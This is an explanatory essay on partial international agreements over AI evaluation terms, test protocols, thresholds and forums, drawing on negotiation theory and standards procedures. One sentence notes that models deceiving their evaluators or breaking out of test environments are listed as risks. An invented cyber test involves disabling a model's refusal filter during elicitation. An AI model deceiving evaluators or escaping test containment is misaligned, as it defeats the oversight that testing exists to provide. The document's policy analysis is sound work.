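# Partial agreements on AI evaluation terms and test procedures in international negotiations

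## What the AI talks are about and what a partial agreement would settle

A partial agreement settles some of the matters in a negotiation and leaves the others open. Negotiators have long used such agreements in arms control and trade, and could now use them in the international talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments in these talks disagree about whether binding limits should apply to the most capable AI systems, who would check and enforce compliance, who should have access to the technology, and who would gain or lose a technological advantage. They may be closer on smaller matters, such as what counts as an AI incident or how to test whether a model can break into a computer network. Negotiators can try to settle those first, but the wider dispute would remain.

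### The wider dispute in late 2026

The United States is willing to discuss how to test AI models, but it rejects global rules and has offered no limits on the models themselves. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, which leaves room for talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Quartz (2026) named as leader of the American delegation, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that nobody should harbour illusions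 about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China asks for universal AI rules made at the United Nations. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said that the UN should be the "main channel", all countries should have an equal part in decisions, AI should stay under human control, and no small group of countries and companies should monopolise its resources (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, 2026). President Xi Jinping had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

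This is the opposite of the American position on the choice of forum. The gap on substance is harder to measure because Sun named no limit on what a developer may train. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, pointed out that China's binding rules fall mainly on companies that offer AI services to the public. A Chinese standards committee lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks, but only in unenforceable guidance. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry in September about American calls to slow the most advanced development, the spokesman attacked "threat narratives" and, on Zhao's reading, took no position on any mechanism. Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", but Xi's own words that week, as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss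 AI incidents*, were about keeping the technology's development under human control. These statements do not show that China is among the states that demand a binding cap on advanced models.

US chip restrictions make all these positions harder to take at face value. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, it also moved to block Chinese companies from renting those chips abroad, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The rule will hurt Chinese developers that train models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National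 Security Council had directed and written it. If so, Bessent's department was drafting a new restriction on China while he prepared for safety talks with Beijing.

The dispute predates this administration. At the first official US-China round on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to the chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Suspicion has since spread to safety proposals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories and that the industry pace its progress. In the same essay he urged measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both parts of such a proposal. Washington, in turn, complains that Chinese companies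 may have copied capabilities from American models by training on their outputs. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Bessent floated sanctions over this, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing Washington of double standards.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already imposes binding duties on AI developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model with standardised protocols, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. The Act does not specify what a standardised protocol contains, so the EU has a practical interest in a common test method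 with or without a global treaty.

The most organised demand for a treaty concerns weapons, which is a separate debate from the one over civilian models. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. In October, a larger group of 163 states had called for negotiations on "an instrument" in a UN General Assembly committee, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement reported in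 Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

No comparable bloc has formed around a treaty on advanced civilian models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). If he is right, a partial agreement is the most the United States and China can reach for some years.

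### Where governments talk

No single forum has all the parties and all the subjects. The main ones are these:

- The US-China dialogue. The two presidents agreed on it in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced, and in September they added a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Every other government is absent, the EU included.
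- The evaluation network, in full the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The members then were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom (which coordinates) and the United States, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. China is not among them, and neither are India and Russia.
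- The weapons talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, and decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text; in November 2026 they agreed to two more years of work. Roughly a third of the world's states are outside the convention, and civilian AI is outside its subject.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. All member states may join the Dialogue; the panel consists of experts who serve in a personal capacity. Nobody is shut out, but Trump's stand against global regulation makes American support for any rules from this quarter doubtful.
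- The AI summits, a series of meetings of governments and companies that started at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. They produce declarations without legal force. Attendance has been wide, with gaps in the signatures: China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not.
- The standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which run a joint committee on AI. American and Chinese experts both take part, through their national standards organisations. Governments as such do not sign the results, and countries without experts to spare have little say.

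China's absence from the evaluation network matters most for a negotiator who wants an agreed test. The network's members have the specialists and the habit of working together, but China has no part in writing the methods they settle among themselves. The network's membership also overlaps with Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported. Six of those ten signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the evaluation network. China has launched its own body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which some in Washington read as a reply to Pax Silica, according to Tsinghua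 CISS. All this gives a Chinese official a reason to be wary of adopting the network's science wholesale, though it doesn't make that science partisan.

### The basic terms, in one invented test

Suppose two governments, A and B, want to know whether an AI model can break into an office computer network without human help. Engineers build 40 practice networks, hide a file in each and instruct the model to fetch it. This is an evaluation, a set of tasks that testers give an AI model or system to measure what it can do or how it behaves. If the engineers keep the tasks and scoring fixed so that others can run them on other models and compare the results, they have made a benchmark.

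A model's score depends on the evaluation protocol as well as the tasks. The protocol is the full set of choices that fix how testers run and score an evaluation: the version of the model, the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools, and what counts as success. Governments A and B give the same model the same tasks, but Government A allows one attempt at each network, and the model fetches 6 of the 40 files, or 15 per cent. Government B allows ten attempts and counts a network as broken if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has the same 15 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 per cent, which comes to 32 files. A real result would probably be lower, since a model that fails to break a network once is likely to fail again.

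Some of those choices concern capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do at the level relevant to the question. Government B's engineers might rewrite the instructions, give the model a command line and switch off the filter that makes it refuse hacking requests. With these changes, the model fetches 16 files on a single attempt, or 40 per cent instead of 15. Whether this is a fair test depends on what B wants to know. B should leave the filter on to learn what an ordinary customer could do, but turn it off to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since a thief would also turn it off.

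A threshold is a measured level at which a duty, warning or restriction applies. If the two governments set one at 50 per cent, the model would be far below it under A's protocol and well above it under B's ten-attempt protocol. Agreeing on a percentage without a protocol settles almost nothing, since each side can choose the test that produces the result it prefers.

Thresholds already in law mostly avoid this trouble by using something easier to count, such as computing power. The American chip rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation that The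 Vanguard USA took from TechCrunch. An official can check it with a chip count and a specification sheet. The European threshold of 10^25 operations is also an amount of computation. Neither number measures what a model can do, and a capability threshold needs an agreed test.

### A word, a procedure, a threshold, a duty

Parties can agree on four things, and each asks more of them than the one before.

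The least demanding partial agreement covers only a term. A and B might agree that "intrusion" means that the model fetched the hidden file with no human help. Each may then test as it likes, or not at all. Sharing a term commits them to little as long as no law or promise depends on it, but even this can go wrong. After the September summit, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI".

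In an agreement on procedure, both governments agree to run the 40 tasks with the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same filter setting. Each has to show a rival part of its testing method, and neither can choose a protocol afterwards that makes its results look better. But the agreement attaches no consequence to the score. The exchange of best practices that Bessent described would commit them to less, because two governments can tell each other how they test without changing anything.

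A threshold gives the score a meaning. Once A and B have agreed that a score of 50 per cent marks a dangerous capability, a government whose leading company has a model that scores 55 per cent faces awkward questions at home and abroad, even if it has promised nothing. Governments that would share a test may therefore refuse to agree on a threshold, which is rational if they expect their own companies to exceed it first.

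A duty requires someone to act, for example by notifying the other government, withholding a model from release or stopping a training run. Negotiating duties reopens the wider dispute. The United States and China may both accept a promise to notify, but a promise to stop training raises the questions of who inspects, what happens to a party that cheats and who falls behind during the pause.

The levels are ordered by how much they commit the parties, but negotiations do not always follow that order. The United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents before either had publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by AFP in The Straits Times, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The EU wrote its duty and its threshold into law and left much of the procedure for later. Starting at a higher level can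 work if someone fills in the lower ones before the first hard case. Otherwise the parties will argue about definitions during a crisis, when each knows which definition suits it.

### Partial in what respect

An agreement at any of the four levels can also be partial by issue, participant or duration. It is partial by issue when the parties settle one subject and leave another open, as Washington and Beijing do when they discuss incidents while the chip controls stay in force. It is partial by participant when only some of the states concerned take part. For example, the evaluation network's members could agree on every technical detail of a test method without China taking part. It is partial by duration when it lapses or comes up for renewal on a set date. A and B might sensibly adopt their cyber test for only one year, because next year's models may solve all 40 tasks.

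The three kinds of gap call for different precautions. If an issue is left out, each party will want to know that the agreement has not weakened its bargaining position on that issue. A participant who is left out may later refuse a text it did not help write, so the members have to decide early whether outsiders can join on equal terms or only sign the finished text. If the agreement has a time limit, each party should consider who will be stronger when it expires. A government that expects its companies to be further ahead in a year will favor a short agreement, so its rival should examine why it wants one.

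## Deciding whether an issue can be settled separately

Choosing to leave one issue open while settling another can be a mistake. If the United States and China agree on what counts as a serious AI incident while they are still arguing about chips, they may gain a term that both can use, but one of them may also have given up something it could have traded for a concession. The outcome depends on the issue, and research on negotiation can help somewhat in predicting it.

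### The case for dividing a dispute

Roger Fisher, a professor at Harvard Law School, made the classic case for dividing issues in a 1964 essay called "Fractionating Conflict". He argued that governments partly choose the size of an issue by how they describe it. Its size depends on who counts as a party on each side, the physical thing in dispute, the principle the parties attach to it, and the precedents a settlement would set for both the substance and the handling of later disputes. When guards stop a truck at a border, two officers who treat it as a question about the truck's papers will settle it sooner than two alliances that treat it as a question about freedom of the road.

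Whether a country accepts international regulation of AI is a large question on all of these measures. How many attempts a model should get in the hypothetical cyber test of Governments A and B is a much smaller one, because engineers can answer it, it involves no question of principle, the two governments can state in writing that it sets no precedent, and each loses little if the answer is wrong.

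*Getting to Yes* (1981), which Fisher wrote with William Ury, recommends settling issues by objective criteria, meaning standards that do not depend on what either side wants, such as a market price, a professional rule or a scientific finding. A buyer and a seller who disagree about the price of a house can look up what similar houses sold for. Governments A and B could similarly measure how many of the 40 practice networks a skilled human intruder breaks into, and judge a model's score against that. They would still have to agree on which human to use, and a government whose companies are ahead would want a very skilled one so that its own models stay below the threshold for longer.

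Mediators of public-policy disputes use joint fact-finding to address questions of fact. Without it, each side in a dispute over a waste site, for example, usually hires its own experts, who contradict each other, and each side keeps believing its own. In joint fact-finding, the parties work together to write the questions, choose the experts and agree on the method before anyone knows the results. They then go through the findings with the experts and note what remains uncertain. They do not have to agree on what to do about the findings.

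A party that accepts a test method before seeing its results will find it awkward to attack the method later for producing an unwelcome result. In AI testing, however, a party that benefits from uncertainty has little reason to take part, and any party that does may reveal to a rival how capable its models are.

### A shared cost model in the Law of the Sea talks

Delegates at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) used a shared analysis on a difficult subject, payments for deep-seabed mining. Companies hoped to mine metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor, outside any country's waters, under contracts with a new International Seabed Authority. In *Financial Arrangements*, Pal (1979) divided the financial questions into what kinds of payment a contractor would make to the Authority, when it would pay, and how much. Nobody had run a commercial mine of this kind,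 so the delegates had no record of profits to consult.

In 1978 J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a computer model of what a deep-seabed mine would cost. Delegates could use it to see how proposed payments would affect a mining company's returns. According to *Getting to Yes*, India had proposed, on behalf of developing countries, an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. In the model, a company would have to pay the $60 million five years before the mine earned anything, which would make mining practically impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on information from mining companies, learned from the model that a company could afford some initial fee, and they also changed their position.

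Fisher and Ury advocated the method, and the story is tidy. James Sebenius, who had worked on the talks for the American side, studied them at greater length and compared the cost model with three other cases. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) concluded that negotiators can use a model that seems independent and credible to learn about the problem, find joint gains and test proposals on artificial common ground. Such a model also helps them save face, because a delegate "convinced" by it can leave an entrenched position without "conceding" to an opponent. Sebenius thought this help was limited where the negotiators' basic values clash.

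The financial talks ran through five sessions between 1977 and 1979 and continued afterward. They produced an agreement on the payments and on how to finance a new international mining entity, as Sebenius recounts in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984). According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), he explained the agreement partly by the long time horizon of seabed mining and by the parties' differing forecasts and attitudes to risk. Such differences make trades possible. A government that expects high metal prices will accept a share of future profits instead of a fee, and a company that fears a poor start will promise more later to pay less at the beginning. The delegates therefore had good reason not to negotiate each financial term separately. They could separate finance from the rest of the treaty and still trade kinds, dates and amounts of payment against one another.

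Then the United States rejected the treaty. Sebenius called the part of his book on these talks "Agreement in the small, disagreement in the large". The Reagan administration objected to the compulsory transfer of mining technology and the weight of the American vote in the Authority, among other things, and a cost model could not settle either of those objections. Kikugawa's thesis traces the negotiation from the 1980 draft treaty through the American rejection to a final agreement in 1994, which set aside most of the detailed payment terms. The delegates had skillfully settled those terms separately, but the wider dispute undid their work.

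A shared model can also face competing models. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) described four models in a later debate about seabed royalties: an African, a Chinese and a German model, and a new one from MIT. The African model put the raw value of cobalt nearly 30 per cent above the next highest estimate, apparently because its builders had projected from a price spike the summer before. The Chinese model came with an argument that royalties should not exceed 2 per cent. The MIT model calculated royalties at a different stage of metal processing from the other three. In the 1970s, few delegations probably had their own model to prefer over a shared one. Several governments now have institutes that test AI, so their situation is closer to that of the 2019 debate.

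### What a separate settlement can cost

Suppose Governments A and B are negotiating the definition of a dangerous capability and inspectors' access to laboratories. For A, getting its way is worth 3 on the definition and 8 on access. For B, it is worth 8 on the definition and 3 on access. If they bargain over both issues together, A can let B write the definition in exchange for writing the access rules, and each gets 8.

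Now suppose they settle the definition first by splitting the difference, so A gets half of 3 and B gets half of 8. Some months later they split access the same way, and A gets half of 8 and B half of 3. Each ends up with 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, assuming that half a victory is worth half as much as a full one and that the value of one issue does not depend on the other. Both compromises looked fair at the time, but each government got 2.5 less than it would have from the trade. By the time they reach access, A has nothing left to offer that B badly wants, unless they reopen the definition.

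Negotiators have long disagreed about whether to allow settled issues to be reopened. According to *The Game of Negotiations*, those who want to put settled issues into effect at once complain that disagreement on a few issues can hold up agreement on many. Their opponents reply that a party can break a deadlock by making a new concession on an issue it has already settled, which speeds up the whole negotiation. The single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, leaves room for such concessions.

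Change one thing in the example. A and B no longer care whose definition they use, only that they use the same one, because then each can read the other's test results. Any common definition is worth 3 to A and 8 to B. They adopt one today and leave access for later. If A eventually gets a share *s* of what it wants on access, the totals are:

- A: 3 + 8*s*
- B: 8 + 3(1 − *s*)

These totals are the same whether the governments hold one negotiation or two. With access split evenly, A has 7 and B has 9.5. Only *s* is left to change, and changing it makes one government better off and the other worse off. Settling the issue separately therefore loses nothing, since no package could improve on this result for both governments.

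A has still lost some leverage, because B wants the common definition more than A does, and A could have withheld its consent until B gave way on access. A mediator may consider the loss minor, but A's foreign minister might disagree.

Bargaining over several issues also gives the parties information about each other's priorities. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled disputes between adversaries and found that a state negotiating over several issues can signal which matters more to it, using the Cold War disputes over Laos and Berlin as an illustration. If A says that access matters most, it weakens its own claim on the definition, which gives B a reason to believe it. If the definition is the only subject, A will naturally call it vital whether or not it is, so B learns nothing from the claim.

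### What the bargaining models assume and prove

Economists have studied issue-by-issue bargaining with mathematical models, usually ones in which two parties take turns making offers and every delay makes the eventual deal worth a little less to them. In *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, Fershtman (1990) modelled parties that fix an agenda and then negotiate the issues in that order. He showed that if they disagree about which issue matters most, as A and B do, the outcome can be inefficient, meaning that another deal would have suited both of them better.

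In Fershtman's model, each party also prefers to begin with the issue that matters least to itself and most to its opponent. Neither party gains anything until they have settled every issue, so if B has already won the definition, it has a large gain waiting and wants to finish quickly. A can then press B harder on access. This is one reason delegations spend weeks fighting over an agenda. It is also a reason to ask why a government is so keen to begin with a particular "technical" term.

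In *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, Inderst modeled parties who choose the agenda for a set of unrelated issues and put each agreement into effect as they reach it. He found that the timing of the issues matters even when the parties are almost perfectly patient, and that bargaining over packages should be the prevailing practice. But his model has several equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither party would depart on its own), and some of them involve considerable delay. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* adds deadlines, with each party unsure of the other's. It found that a package deal was better for each party than negotiating the issues in sequence or in parallel.

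Laboratory evidence supports this. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022) had people bargain over prices and over which issues to include in the deal. Participants often found the efficient set of issues without information about the individual parts, but the good agreements depended heavily on a procedure that let them bargain over bundles of issues. More information raised the rate of agreement when there was little to gain, though it could also backfire. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021), an earlier draft, notes that bargainers can also leave out an issue that seems to prevent agreement, and many partial agreements come about this way.

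It is uncertain how much of this applies to evaluation terms. Most of these models treat an issue as something to divide or sell, but a common definition may fully serve both parties. In that case, the proof of inefficiency doesn't apply, as the changed example illustrates. The results also depend a good deal on whether settled issues take effect immediately, and under some assumptions settling issues in sequence is better for both sides. Finally, two players with two issues can find a trade far more easily than a hundred governments with a dozen, so the ideal package may not be available.

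### Why a shared term still has winners

Few terms are as neutral as the one in the changed example. Motorists care only that everyone drives on the same side of the road, but governments usually prefer one of the possible standards. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), studied this in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. Pure coordination problems, in which states mainly wanted to avoid a bad outcome such as interference, caused little conflict. One example was the allocation of the radio spectrum before the 1970s.

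New technologies then changed who was powerful and who wanted what. States still agreed on which outcomes to avoid, but they disagreed on which solution to adopt, and relative bargaining power largely decided which one prevailed. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as with radio broadcasting and remote sensing, they created no common rules. On Krasner's account, the stronger states "have simply done what they pleased". An AI evaluation term can likewise be uncontroversial while it only helps engineers compare findings, then become contested once a government works out whose companies a given wording favours.

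Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that an agreement is easier to enforce between states that will deal with each other for decades, since a state that cheats today can expect retaliation for years. But he argued that these states also bargain harder over the terms, because they will live with them for just as long.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states each hold out for their preferred version of a deal, and whoever gives in first concedes it. In the second, they carry out the deal and each is tempted to cheat. If they don't agree at once, the average delay is

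(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are the yearly values to the first state of its preferred deal and its rival's (the second state gets 1 minus that value), *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. Fearon gives an example that fits a dispute over wording. Each state loses 5 a year without any agreement, gets 0 from the rival's version and 1 from its own. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average delay is one year, and they have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. (This is the slowest equilibrium, and in others they settle sooner.) If they discount by only 5 per cent, the formula gives an average delay of two years and a 39 per cent chance of agreeing within the first. The prize has become larger and waiting has become cheaper.

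By the same arithmetic, if drafters halve the gap between the two versions, so that *x* − *y* is 0.5, the average delay at a 10 per cent discount rate falls from a year to less than six months. Fearon also found that states settle faster, on average, when the gains from cooperating last only a limited time. A definition that expires after a year should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one.

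His main result assumes that only two deals are possible, which he admits is a strong assumption. In the standard models, states that can offer any compromise and know each other's costs agree immediately. Uncertainty can still cause delay, because a state may hold out to show that it is able to wait. Drafting falls between having only two options and being able to offer any compromise, since negotiators can usually find a compromise wording, but it is sometimes meaningless.

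Quick agreement is not always a good sign either. Fearon predicts that when states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they will not bargain seriously and may sign vague texts for political purposes. Two rivals that quickly accept a definition may therefore have found a true coordination problem, or they may expect the definition to have no practical effect.

### A test of separability

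A negotiator can turn these results into four questions to ask about any term:

1. Does the term decide whom a duty, warning or restriction binds? If it does, the parties are really negotiating the duty.
2. Could a party trade it for something else? If one side cares much more than the other about the wording, it may belong in a package.
3. Does each side lose while they have no common term? If only one does, the other can charge for its consent.
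4. Can the parties reverse it? An expiry date or a right to revise lowers the stakes, but a government cannot take back a secret it has disclosed.

Whether a term decides who is bound should carry the most weight, because such a term will usually also be worth trading for concessions on other issues. If the answer suggests that a term can't be settled separately, the parties don't have to drop it. They can divide it into smaller terms, as Fisher advised, and ask again about each one.

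The two governments can settle the meaning of "capability elicitation" separately, along with a promise to report what each tester did. The term describes something testers do, and agreeing on its meaning binds nobody by itself. Neither government is likely to give up anything valuable for its preferred wording, and they can revise the wording every year. If they intend to compare results, both lose without a common term, because each may conclude that a model is weak when the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities.

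The amount of elicitation, however, should be negotiated together with the threshold. In the invented cyber test, changing the amount moved the model's score from 15 to 40 per cent, enough to decide whether a duty that began at 30 per cent applied. The governments should also keep the term separate from any exchange of techniques, because they could not undo such an exchange.

"Dangerous autonomy" is a poor candidate for a separate agreement by almost every criterion. The word "dangerous" sets a threshold, so the government whose companies expect to cross it first will want something in return for accepting a low one, perhaps access to the other side's test results. Both countries would suffer if a system ran out of control, but the lack of a shared term harms them less, since each can set its own threshold in the meantime. An agreement would also be hard to reverse, because a government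 that has publicly called a level of autonomy dangerous will struggle to explain later why a model above that level is safe.

The governments can separate the two words, though. Testers can measure autonomy, for example by the length of the jobs a model completes without human help. The governments could agree on that measure now and leave "dangerous" for the package.

Whether the definition of **serious incident** can be settled separately depends on what the term triggers. In the US-China incident channel, it might determine only when one government calls the other. Both governments would lose by arguing about that during an emergency, and officials could change the list of incidents without asking a legislature. The EU's AI Act, however, has a reporting duty with its own definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU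 cannot revise that definition in a side meeting, so a wider agreement that includes the EU should state that the shared term does not change the reporting duty.

The contents of the list need the same scrutiny. Stephen Wu's question about a stolen model is related to the American complaint about copied capabilities. If the list includes theft, a call about an incident becomes an accusation, and China has a reason to ask for something in exchange. The two governments would do better to start with events that threaten both of them regardless of who is at fault, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer stop, and leave theft for the talks on technology.

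## Choosing a forum and what standards bodies can settle

Governments that have found a term or a test they can settle separately still have to choose a forum. The choice affects who writes the text, whether a single government can block it and how much weight it carries afterwards. It also affects how long agreement takes, which matters because a test written this year may be too easy for next year's models.

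### Five kinds of forum

| Forum | Who may take part | How it decides | How long it takes | Authority of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political talks | Governments that accept each other as parties | Every party must agree | Days at a summit, years for a treaty | Anything from a press statement to binding law |
| Expert group under a political mandate | Specialists whom governments nominate | Usually consensus, after which the political body adopts or shelves the report | Often several years | Advice, until the political body adopts it |
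| Network of government institutes | Members and those they invite | Members agree among themselves | Months | Guidance without legal force |
| Standards body | National standards organisations and the experts they send | Consensus while drafting, then a vote | Up to about three years, sometimes four | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Unofficial dialogue | Anyone the organisers invite | Participants agree in their own names | Weeks to years | None, though governments may borrow the text |

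Two governments can reach an agreement in political talks without anyone else's consent, but their other disputes can undermine it. If the US-China dialogue produced a shared definition, a new chip rule or a change of president could suddenly end its use.

An expert group gives specialists some distance from those quarrels. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, used one in the late 1970s to write rules for laboratories that test chemicals. According to the OECD, the United States led the group, which included specialists from 17 countries and three international organisations. The governments were not obliged to adopt the rules, but in 1981 they made them part of a binding decision.

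The evaluation network is quicker. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and by February had published practices for automated testing on which they had a "preliminary consensus", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST added that the United States takes part to advance practices that, among other things, "counter authoritarian influence". That gives Beijing another reason to be wary of the network's methods.

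In unofficial dialogues, by contrast, American and Chinese experts can try out wording, as they have done in joint glossaries, and either government can disown it without consequences.

A text can pass through several of these forums. Experts might draft a definition unofficially, a standards body might refine it, and ministers might then cite the standard by number. Each transfer adds people who can reopen the text, so the first drafters should keep a record of why they chose each word.

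### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through committees of national standards organisations. Those that promise to take an active part in a committee are its participating members. In 2026 the two bodies adopted a single rulebook for the first time, and ISO/IEC (2026) set out these steps:

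1. A national organisation, or another body with the right to do so, proposes a standard. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must promise to send experts (four in a small committee).
2. The experts write a working draft and revise it until they agree.
3. The committee circulates the draft for comment, normally for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. It repeats this until the chair finds a consensus. The chair can skip the stage if the experts already agree and the text is good enough.
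4. All national organisations, including those outside the committee, can vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical reasons.
5. If the committee then makes technical changes, it usually holds a final six-week vote under the same rule. Nobody may change the substance after that.
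6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard within six weeks.

The votes and the comment period normally take 38 weeks in total, not counting time for writing or revising. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend trying out a test method does not count towards the limit, which would help the drafters of an AI test.

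Consensus has a looser meaning in ISO and IEC than in the weapons talks in Geneva, where one objection can block a text. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The drafters must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leaders judge whether an objector is an important part of the interests concerned. They must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may proceed if they can't.

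A government can therefore be outvoted. The parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 25 participating members at its meeting in May 2026, including China, India, Russia and the United States. If those 25 were the only voters on a draft, seven votes against would defeat it, since six are 24 per cent of the total and seven are 28. The ten EU countries on the list could together block a draft, but China and the United States could not do so by themselves. The committee could thus adopt a definition that both powers had opposed, and the standard would be valid but useless for an agreement between them.

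Committees can also publish less final documents. A Technical Specification, which needs a two-thirds vote, suits a subject that is still developing. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, but ISO or IEC must convert or withdraw it within six years. A Technical Report also needs a simple majority, but it can contain only information, not requirements. Competing specifications on one subject are allowed, so two governments could publish rival test methods side by side until experience shows which is better.

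### The AI committee and Europe's late standards

The joint AI committee, Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO. China is a participating member and hosted the first meeting, in Beijing in 2018. In December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page. iTeh's standards catalogue, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards as of April 2026.

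The committee's main work on terminology is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines more than a hundred AI terms. It was published in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the committee has since been preparing an amendment on generative AI. The committee also issued an overview of testing as a Technical Specification in 2025 and began a further part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These documents help testers plan and describe their work, but they do not specify the tasks, tools or number of attempts for testing whether a model can break into a network, so Governments A and B would still have to write their own protocol.

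To speed up standard-setting, NIST has started a "Zero Draft" project, in which it collects comments on a draft before giving it to a standards body. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for using such work. It also argues that if countries with different rules rely on the same evaluations, companies can sell across borders more cheaply, whether or not each country makes the evaluations compulsory.

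The European Union has found that standards can take longer to write than the law they support. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission has officially cited such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The drafters missed their deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups to finish the delayed drafts and dropped the final vote for any draft that passed the earlier vote, hoping to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

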